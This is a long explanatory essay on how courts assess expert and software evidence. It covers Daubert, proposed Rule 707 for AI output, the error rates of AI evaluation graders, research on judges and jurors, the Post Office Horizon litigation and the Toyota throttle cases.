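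Under the current Federal Rules of Evidence (2023), the side that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets each requirement. The opinion must also reflect "a reliable application" of the method. Capra had wanted a ban on overstatement, and this wording is a milder version. He had surveyed reported federal criminal cases and found that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of them. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and other critics predicted disputes over every use of the word "definitely".

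The amended rule could matter a great deal for claims about rare failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an expert can reasonably say that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. An opinion that the system "does not fail" goes further than the tests support, and the judge should exclude it. Some courts have taken the rule seriously. In May 2025 the federal appeals court for patent cases ordered a new trial on $20 million in damages against Google because the contracts an expert had relied on did not support his opinion.

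State courts set their own rules, and some, including New York's and Illinois's, still use *Frye*. It is unclear whether the choice of test matters much. *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, a 2005 paper by Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon, examined how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court. If defendants thought *Daubert* protected them better, they should have moved cases less often from state courts that adopted it, but Cheng and Yoon found no such effect. Their study measured lawyers' expectations rather than judges' decisions, but the result is consistent with the disputes over TrueAllele, in which courts applying different tests mostly reached the same answer.

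### Proposed Rule 707 and automated graders

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so it doesn't apply when someone offers a program's output without one. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

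The committee responded by proposing Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

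Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Capra expected courts to apply the rule only to machine output that "approximates or replicates human thinking". The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, was less confident. AAJ (2026) noted that the proposal exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, and that a Google Maps result is very different from a thermometer reading.

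In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out a new draft in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

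The committee held an expert panel on draft Rule 707 in Boston on October 15, and the panelists struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Rule 707 is still a draft with no legal force, and it may never be adopted.

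Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them unless courts have reason to trust the statement. Furman's committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. In Canada, Ontario's rules committee has proposed making parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, while judges decide case by case whether the result is reliable, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

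The new draft of Rule 707 would probably cover some of the scores that developers publish about their models. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and developers often have a second model grade the answers because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Suppose a developer offers such a score to show that its chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice. The chatbot's answers would probably fall outside the rule, since they show what the product did, much as a video shows what a car did. But a human witness would usually need expertise to judge whether an answer is medically dangerous, so the rule would probably cover the grader's score if the developer offered it without an expert witness.

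That may not happen often, because a developer would normally have one of its scientists present the score, and Rule 702 already applies to the scientist. If a plaintiff offers the company's bad score only to show that managers had received a warning, the court doesn't need to decide whether the score was right. A script that checks multiple-choice answers against a key might count as ordinary software.

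Under either rule, the judge should want to know how often the grader is wrong. Let r be the true rate of dangerous answers, s the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is then

s × r + f × (1 − r).

Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999. The reported rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true one. Someone who knows s and f exactly can work backwards to the true rate:

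r = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

But if f is 1.05% instead of 1%, the same 1.09% implies a true rate of about 0.04%, less than half as high. So a grader that looks 99% accurate can be almost useless for measuring rare failures unless people check the answers it flags. Here they would have to read 1,089 answers, which is quite feasible, but they would still miss the 10 dangerous answers that the grader didn't flag.

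The committee's draft note would have judges ask whether anyone has validated a system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it, and whether the opponent had access to it. These are also good questions to ask about a grader. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that generally speaks for corporate defendants, asks whether the other side can properly test a score at trial when there is no expert to question, even if the judge admits it.

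### Do judges notice bad science?

*Daubert* requires judges to evaluate scientific methods, which few of them have trained to do. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in his partial dissent that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges would be too.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly approved of their role in screening science, and large majorities called each of the main *Daubert* factors useful. When asked how they would apply these factors, about 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. Far more showed a clear understanding of peer review (71%) and general acceptance (82%), for which a judge can rely on what other people think of the work.

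These figures probably make judges look worse than they are in court. The researchers asked for explanations in an interview and did not count vague answers as understanding. A judge who can't define an error rate on request may still follow a good brief about one. But the judge has to rely on lawyers for that brief, who may not understand error rates either.

A better test is to give judges a flawed study and see whether they notice. For *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff sent 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual-harassment case in which the plaintiff's expert had run an experiment. In one version the experiment was sound. In others it lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or used an assistant who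 knew what the experiment was supposed to show. The researchers also varied whether the study had passed peer review. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one, and peer review made no clear difference.

However, only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence. About 18 judges read each of the eight versions, and on average three of them would have admitted it. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Some judges may also have rejected the testimony for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as thinking that jurors didn't need a psychologist to understand harassment.

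A newer experiment, from 2019, had a similar result. Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera gave judges, lawyers and mock jurors a case in which an expert relied on a psychological test. They varied the test's reliability (how consistent its results were) and its validity (whether it measured what it was supposed to). Neither affected the decisions of any of the three groups. Both experiments used psychology, and judges might be better at assessing evidence about a broken machine. But AI evaluations are more like psychological tests than inspections of a machine, because they also sample behaviour and raise the question of whether a score measures what its name suggests.

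### What helps jurors

The Supreme Court said in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence were the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". These methods work only if jurors can use what they hear. In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 adults eligible for jury service a child-abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of children's memory. The participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the results.

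*The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) reports that mock jurors who heard a second expert criticise the first became more sceptical, but they were as sceptical of good testimony as of bad. This happened even when the second expert explained what was wrong with the first one's methods. If real jurors behave this way, a company facing strong evidence can gain by hiring an expert to disagree with it.

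Cross-examination has done better, at least for one type of flaw. Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that mock jurors could learn from it to notice a missing control group. The lawyer has to know about the flaw first, so needs an expert and access to the study.

Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett ran a much larger experiment in 2021, with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. A prosecution expert matched a fingerprint to the defendant, and some participants also heard a defence expert. A general explanation of how fingerprint examiners make mistakes weakened the prosecution's evidence. Testimony that the print was unusable, or came from someone else, weakened it more. This suggests that jurors listen to opposing experts, but the experiment didn't test whether they could tell a justified rebuttal from an unjustified one.

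Jurors may rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the science. Joel Cooper and colleagues showed this in 1996 with a mock trial about whether PCBs had made a worker ill, the same question as in *Joiner*. Participants found an expert with outstanding credentials more persuasive than one with modest credentials when the testimony was complicated, but credentials made little difference when it was simple. In a dispute over a frontier AI model, the developer's witnesses may well have the better credentials, because the developer employs many of the people who know most about such models.

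A big advantage of mock trials is that the researcher plants the flaw and knows it is there. But most are poor imitations of a real trial. Participants typically read a transcript or watch a short video, and often vote without discussing the case. A real jury may listen for weeks before deliberating, and a juror who once worked in a laboratory can explain to the others why a control group matters. Real lawyers also choose which weaknesses to attack. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people overlook certain flaws without help, but weaker evidence of how often that changes a verdict.

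### Experts and the side that pays them

Cross-examination is supposed to expose experts who slant their opinions to please a client, but it is less effective against those who sincerely believe they are neutral.

Daniel Murrie and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of sex offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Everyone scored the same four offenders on two standard risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

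The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average "prosecution" expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the "defence" experts did. The gaps were generally larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires judgements of traits like remorse, than on a scale based mostly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the gap can't be due to lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. Lawyers do pick their experts in real cases, so the gap there may be wider. The same researchers had already seen this pattern in Texas hearings on whether to confine offenders after their sentences. Expecting a hostile cross-examination might make some experts more careful, and nobody in the experiment expected one. The study also covers only one profession, but an engineer who decides whether a chatbot's answer is "harmful"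 makes much the same kind of judgement as a psychologist who scores remorse. Fixed grading rules and graders who don't know which side is paying should both reduce the gap.

Chat logs can make an expert's partisanship easier to see. After a fatal explosion at a Houston factory in 2020, an engineer working as an expert for 3M used ChatGPT to help prepare his report. He handed over about 350 pages of the chats at his deposition, without a court order. They included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M. Federal courts have not settled whether experts must disclose such chats. A magistrate judge ordered an expert in a case against Shell to do so, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

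### What the malpractice files show

In medicine, at least, the results of real cases are further from random than we would expect if jurors miss flaws and experts lean towards their clients.

David Studdert and colleagues studied 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five US insurers in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006). Physicians read each file and judged whether the patient had suffered an injury and whether a medical error had caused it. The researchers then compared those judgements with who got paid:

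| Reviewers' conclusion | Claims | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 889 | 73% |
| Injury, but no error | 515 | 28% |
| No injury | 37 | 16% |

Payment therefore matched the reviewers' view about three-quarters of the time. The mistakes hurt patients more often than doctors, as 236 patients injured by an error got nothing, while 151 claimants were paid without an injury caused by error. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and for every dollar that went to patients, another 54 cents was spent on lawyers, experts, courts and other costs.

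The study is less reassuring about juries than it looks, because trials decided only about 15% of the claims. It mostly shows that insurers and lawyers can sort strong cases from weak ones when they bargain, perhaps partly by considering what a jury would do. The reviewers could also see how each claim had ended, although they were told to ignore it. And the files leave out injured patients who never sued, including those whose lawyers turned down the case because an expert would cost too much.

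Philip Peters's *Doctors and Juries* (2007) pools earlier studies that compared malpractice verdicts with the opinions of physicians who reviewed the cases. Doctors won 80% to 90% of the trials in which reviewers thought the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% of the borderline ones, and about half of those with strong evidence. Jurors responded to the strength of the evidence, and when they disagreed with the reviewers, they usually favoured the doctor.

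Assuming the same for AI would be risky. Malpractice lawyers have thousands of earlier cases, hospitals keep detailed records, and doctors broadly agree on what good care looks like. There is no comparable collection of closed case files on chatbots, and independent reviewers would probably disagree more about what a careful developer should have done.

### Should lay jurors decide at all?

Some of this evidence supports taking technical cases away from juries. Jurors miss basic flaws in expert testimony and rely on credentials. Since they don't explain their verdict, a judge usually can't tell whether they understood an expert's testimony or just liked the expert. A specialist tribunal would at least have to give reasons.

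But the usual alternative to a jury is one generalist judge, and Chorn and Kovera's judges did no better than their mock jurors. In the classic comparison, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), judges in 3,576 criminal trials reported how they would have decided the case. They agreed with the jury 78% of the time. Disagreement was no more common when the evidence was difficult, though one would expect it to be if juries were failing to understand that evidence. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the study in 2005 with more than 300 trials and found about the same level of agreement. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because a judge and a jury can both believe the same bad expert.

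Real jurors also seem more critical than the experiments suggest. Shari Diamond and colleagues filmed 50 civil juries in Arizona and saw jurors discuss the substance of the experts' testimony and consider who was paying the experts.

Another argument for juries is that many disputes about safety depend on what an ordinary buyer would expect of a product, or on whether a company behaved reasonably, and engineers have no special authority on either question. Jurors also don't hope for a job with the developer or depend on it for research funding, as a specialist might, and a bad jury affects only one case. These are good reasons to let jurors decide what level of risk is acceptable, but weaker reasons to let them decide technical questions, such as whether a grader's error rate is 1% or 1.05%.

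### Experts who work for the court

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert instead of relying only on experts the parties hire. The appointed expert reports their findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert before and during trial.

Judges rarely appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s and found that only about a fifth of those who replied had ever done so. Many saw it as a departure from the usual system, in which the parties choose the evidence. They may also have worried about the expert's influence. Judges reported an outcome inconsistent with the appointed expert's advice in only 2 of 58 cases. The experts may have been right, but if any were wrong, the rest of the trial did little to correct them.

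The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said that implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and some early juries awarded millions of dollars. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama, who was coordinating the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists, one each in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. After reviewing the research and hearing from the parties' experts, the panel reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers questioned the panel members on video so that courts around the country could use the testimony without calling the scientists each time.

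The Institute of Medicine, a health adviser to the US government, reached a similar conclusion in 1999, which suggests that the panel read the evidence correctly. The panel's report also made the remaining claims about immune disease much harder to win. But it came late, after Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and manufacturers had agreed to pay large sums. The plaintiffs also disputed the panel's neutrality, objecting that one member had financial ties to a defendant while serving on it, but Pointer let the report stand.

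The panel's answer also covered only certain diseases, not the overall safety of implants. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, and in 2019 a manufacturer recalled some textured implants worldwide because of it. This doesn't contradict the panel, which had considered different diseases. Similarly, a court that appointed experts to decide whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would learn little about whether it helps people make weapons.

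### Experts questioned together

Australian courts often question the parties' experts together. Lawyers call this concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet, usually without the lawyers, and write a joint report listing what they agree on, what they don't, and why. At the hearing they take the oath together, and the judge works through the list. Each expert can answer the others and put questions to them, and the lawyers can still cross-examine.

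In Ruiz's case, the two engineers might agree that the software detected the truck and disagree only about whether it should have braked, which could save days of testimony. It is also harder for an expert to bluff when the person best able to notice is sitting beside them.

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, evaluated the method in 2005. Its members thought that it made the experts' opinions easier to compare and improved the quality of the evidence. England has formally allowed it since 2013. But the tribunal members' views are the impressions of people who run hearings, and a hearing can run smoothly and still reach the wrong answer. Gary Edmond, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) that judges' enthusiasm rested on an idealised picture of how scientists behave, and that a shared session would not by itself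 remove bias.

The bias that Murrie and colleagues measured had affected the experts' scores before anyone could have questioned them. A confident speaker can also dominate a discussion, and judges have mostly used the method in cases without a jury, so courts have little experience of how jurors would respond. Agreement between experts is only as reliable as the data they share. If both engineers have only the carmaker's own test results, they can agree on everything in the joint report and both be wrong about the truck.

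## Two software systems tested in court: Post Office Horizon and Toyota's throttle control

Two disputes over software went on long enough for several adjudicators to consider the same system. One concerned Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, and the other concerned the electronic throttle in Toyota's cars. In each dispute, some proceedings found a fault and others did not, so comparing them may show what made the difference.

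### Horizon in the ordinary courts

The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000, and Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, used it for tasks ranging from selling stamps to paying out benefits. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. If the count was short, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference or, for larger sums, ask for time to pay. Mr Justice Fraser explained in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) that nobody could record a dispute on the system, and that a branch could not open for the next period until the subpostmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures.

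Some people who could not explain a shortfall paid it from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong, which is a crime. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself and used Horizon's figures to help secure more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, contested a shortfall of about £25,000 in a civil case. He had no lawyer or computer expert at the trial. In 2007 a High Court judge, sitting without a jury, treated Castleton's signed accounts as binding unless he could prove them wrong, and concluded that Horizon had been working properly "in all material respects". Castleton had to pay about £321,000 towards the Post Office's legal costs, and went bankrupt.

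Seema Misra stood trial in Surrey in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her expert suggested several ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but he could not show that any of them had happened at her branch, and an engineer from Fujitsu testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

### The presumption that a computer was working

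In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors and anyone else relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it, as Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*.

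The presumption comes from older cases about mechanical instruments, and Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that it does not suit software. Anyone with a watch can see that a clock has stopped, but a program may handle millions of transactions correctly and fail only when two rare events coincide, and the wrong figure looks just like a right one.

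The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), if the defence shows that the software may not have been working, the side relying on it must prove that it was. In practice, most subpostmasters could not show this. The barrister Paul Marshall said, as Computer Weekly reported, that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could do was point to the shortfalls.

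It is hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Solicitors Journal says that the Post Office argued for the change in the law and then took advantage of it. However, Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Castleton lost partly because of a different rule, about signed accounts. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court examined Horizon in their cases. The old section might not have saved them either, because a Fujitsu engineer would easily have met its standard. In 1992 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for the computer behind them.

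The presumption probably harmed defendants mainly because they needed evidence of a fault to rebut it, and Fujitsu controlled the records, including a list of the faults.

### A trial about the software

More than 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. Their quantified claims came to about £18.7 million, or a little over £30,000 each. By the time Fraser gave his judgment on Horizon, the two sides had spent about £27 million on the litigation. It would have made no sense to spend that much on a dispute over one branch's accounts. The group could afford to sue because a commercial funder paid much of its costs in return for a share of any winnings.

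Fraser managed the whole litigation and split it into separate trials. The first concerned the subpostmasters' contracts. The second, in 2019, concerned 15 agreed questions about Horizon and did not require him to decide why any particular claimant's accounts were short. The subpostmasters therefore had to show that bugs could cause shortfalls, but did not have to reconstruct events in hundreds of branches many years earlier.

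For this they needed Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which described problems with the system and how to deal with them. Unlike many people who challenge a system, they knew the log by name, and they asked for it in April 2016. The Post Office's solicitors replied that the documents were not relevant, "if they exist". They later accepted that the log existed but said that it had nothing to do with the claims. By 2017 the Post Office was also saying that it did not control the log, which belonged to Fujitsu. Its barrister told Fraser that the log was "a complete red herring", and gave the example of a printer that needed a kick on the left-hand side.

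The barrister then suggested letting the experts look at the log as a compromise. Both found it highly relevant, and the Post Office's own expert, Robert Worden, called the entries "a rich source of evidence". The entries also led the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, to Fujitsu's reports on individual incidents. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of these reports two weeks before the experts' own reports were due. Its contract with Fujitsu turned out to give it a right to the log. Fraser thought Fujitsu had badly misinformed the Post Office about what the log contained, but he found the Post Office's ignorance surprising after 17 years. About 5,000 more log entries surfaced only after the trial.

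In a February 2006 record, Fujitsu engineer Anne Chambers wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". That December she testified for the Post Office at Castleton's trial. The judge heard about a fault at a branch in Falkirk but saw no evidence of it at Castleton's. Fraser had records from many branches, so he could see a pattern that would not have been visible in a trial about one branch.

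Other records showed Fujitsu staff blaming users for errors that engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen happen. These records made it easier to believe the subpostmasters who gave evidence. One of them, Mr Latif, said he had moved £2,000 between terminals and the money had disappeared from the system. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the procedure. Latif had trained other subpostmasters for the Post Office, and Fraser believed him.

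### Who else could change the accounts

A shortfall is evidence against the subpostmaster only if nobody else could have altered the figures. Fraser found that the Post Office had made misleading public statements about whether anyone else could. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in Horizon's early years, said that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses disputed this at first but later accepted it. Horizon's chief architect, testifying for the Post Office, confirmed that such a transaction would look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

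The experts agreed that anyone with a kind of access called APPSUP could do more or less whatever they liked to the data. Fujitsu's staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. There are no logs of who had such powerful access before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone had logged on and off.

None of this shows that Fujitsu's staff stole anything, or that most of those 2,175 sessions touched a branch's accounts. The staff needed some access to repair the system. But a court should not accept a prosecutor's claim that only the subpostmaster could have caused a change if Fujitsu's logs can't rule out anyone else.

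### What "robust" meant

The Post Office had said for years that no computer system was perfect but that Horizon was "robust". When Fraser asked both sides what they meant by the word, the claimants said it was hard to define, and the Post Office asked for more time. He settled on a definition close to the one the Post Office eventually gave, which was that a system's robustness is how effectively it manages the risks of its inevitable imperfections, and their consequences. On this definition, a system can have bugs and still be robust, but a company can't defend itself merely by saying that all software has bugs.

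One expert, Coyne, tested the claim by working upwards from individual incidents in Fujitsu's records. Another, Worden, started with the system's overall reliability and estimated how often a bug would affect any one branch. The Post Office's barrister used reasoning like Worden's to suggest that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a bug.

Even if that were true, it would not answer the question that mattered in a prosecution. Suppose that 10,000 branches each complete 12 sets of accounts a year, and that bugs create a large false shortfall in 1 set in 10,000. The average branch would have to wait 833 years for one. But there would be 12 of them across the country every year, or 180 in 15 years. If theft and human error cause another 24 large shortfalls a year that nobody can explain, then

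share of unexplained shortfalls caused by bugs = 12 / (12 + 24) = 1/3.

So a system can be right 99.99% of the time and still cause a third of the cases that reach an investigator. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because Fujitsu did not keep the records needed to calculate them. But the claimants had made the same point in their written case, and Fraser accepted that the question was what had caused a shortfall, given that one had occurred.

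He found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was slightly better, but its robustness was "questionable" and did not justify the Post Office's confidence. With both versions, there was a material risk that the software had caused a given shortfall. The version introduced in 2017 was far more robust, as both experts agreed. The Post Office's claim was therefore roughly true of the system it was using by the time of the trial, but false of the one it had used to prosecute people.

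The strongest support for these findings came from the Post Office's own expert, Worden, who accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. He still thought Horizon was robust, partly because Post Office staff corrected errors by hand, issuing more than 100,000 corrections a year. Fraser left these corrections out because the parties' agreed definition of the "Horizon System" did not include them. A definition that included them would have strengthened the Post Office's argument, although the 12 bugs had caused lasting errors despite the corrections.

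The parties received a draft of the judgment in November 2019 and settled for £57.75 million in December, a few days before Fraser published the final version. The lawyers and the funder took most of the money.

### Overturned convictions and unfinished reform

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon and disclose what it knew had made the prosecutions an abuse of the court's process. It upheld three other convictions because the evidence in those cases did not depend on Horizon.

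Appeals were slow. In 2024, after a television drama caused a public outcry, Parliament quashed around 900 convictions at once, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people. Parliament had decided that Horizon tainted all of these convictions, without determining who had taken money.

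A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has examined what people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, a question Fraser had left open. The inquiry can compel evidence without anyone having to sue, but it cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. Its first volume, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their families. It said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

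Fraser's findings also do not cover the programs that the Post Office used before Horizon. In May 2026 the Post Office confirmed that it would contest three appeals against older convictions, two of which involved a program called Capture. Its chairman had previously told MPs that legislation should overturn such convictions. The commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice was considering around 30 more cases.

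The presumption remains in force after the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025 and suggested that a new rule might distinguish evidence generated by software from text messages merely stored on a phone. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed matching the scrutiny to the type of system, with the strictest tests for complex probabilistic programs.

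In the House of Lords, Chakrabarti and others proposed bringing back section 69 in February 2026, then withdrew the amendment. The following month they proposed a more flexible version, which would have let courts use computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew that too, after the minister indicated that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, according to Hansard. The presumption remained in place, and Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for more than a decade, called this an "absurdity".

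The main objection to reform is that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so making prosecutors prove that every device worked could cause long delays. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India are stricter than England and their courts still function. The March amendment would also have met much of the objection, because prosecutors would not have had to prove that a phone worked unless someone questioned it.

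A harder problem is that a party who questions the evidence may be unable to test it. Baroness Kidron asked how the victim of a computer error could make a case "without having proper access to the system", as Hansard records. The Ministry of Justice said that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading the court. Even if Misra's prosecutors had needed to prove that Horizon worked, they would have called the same engineer, and her expert would still have lacked the error log.

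### NASA and Toyota's throttle

In older cars a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. Toyota replaced the cable with sensors, a computer and a motor. In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control and crashed near San Diego, killing all four people in it. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and sticking pedals, but many drivers said their cars had surged forward without either problem, and suspected the electronics.

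The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers spent about ten months investigating, mainly on the 2005 Camry. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In one faulty pedal they found a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal that can cause a short circuit. They also worked out that a particular combination of two electrical faults could make the computer open the throttle without a warning. But such faults should have left traces in Toyota's repair records, and NASA found no sign that they had caused the accidents.

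The report, published in February 2011, said that NASA had found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers described. It added that the system was too complex to prove that it could not cause them, and that the absence of proof that it had done so "does not vindicate the system". Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, went further than the report, announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

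NHTSA had other reasons to doubt that the electronics were at fault. It read the crash recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and more than half of the recorders showed no braking. This suggests that many drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. People do this in every make of car, and usually remain convinced that they were pressing the brake.

### What the second review found

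By then, hundreds of people were suing Toyota. Many of the cases were before one federal judge in California, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could share the cost of a second review. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, led a team that studied the code in a guarded room for about a year and a half. In October 2013, he described the results to an Oklahoma jury in *Bookout v. Toyota*.

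The computer in a Camry runs many small programs, called tasks, which take turns using the processor. A list in its memory records which tasks should be running. If one bit in that list flips from 1 to 0, a task can stop while everything else keeps running, a failure engineers call task death.

Barr was most worried about a task that calculated how far to open the throttle, which the court called "Task X" to keep its real name secret. If Task X stopped running, the motor could keep the throttle at the last position it received, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. Task X also ran many of the checks meant to detect faults, so the same failure could leave the throttle open and disable the protection against it.

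That makes Task X a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone can make the whole system dangerous. Philip Koopman, a software safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the jury about another. The Camry's pedal had two sensors so that one could expose a fault in the other, but both signals passed through the same converter on one chip. A fault in that converter could corrupt both signals and go undetected.

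The Camry had fail-safes outside Task X. One was a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless the software regularly signals that it is working. But those signals came from a part of the system that kept running after a task died, so the watchdog would not restart the computer. A second chip could cut the throttle, but it reacted to a change in the brake pedal. If the driver was already braking when Task X died, the chip might do nothing until the driver fully released the brake, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car.

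Barr's team had also learned things that NASA did not know. Toyota had told NASA that the computer's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr testified that in the 2005 Camry it could not. Toyota estimated that the software used 41% of one important area of memory. Barr put the figure at 94% or more and said an overflow could corrupt the list of tasks next to it. When a test engineer deliberately flipped a specific bit in a Camry running on rollers, the task stopped running and the throttle stayed open.

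### What the *Bookout* jury decided

Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in September 2007 when her 2005 Camry failed to slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and one rear tyre left a skid mark about 150 feet long. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, which allowed it to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury decided the amount, so no appeals court reviewed the verdict.

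The jurors must have thought it more likely than not that a defect in the car caused the crash, but they did not say which defect. Barr showed what the software could do if its memory became corrupted, but not that this had happened on the ramp. Nobody could have found a flipped bit in Bookout's car, because the computer kept no record of task deaths and switching off the engine would have erased the evidence.

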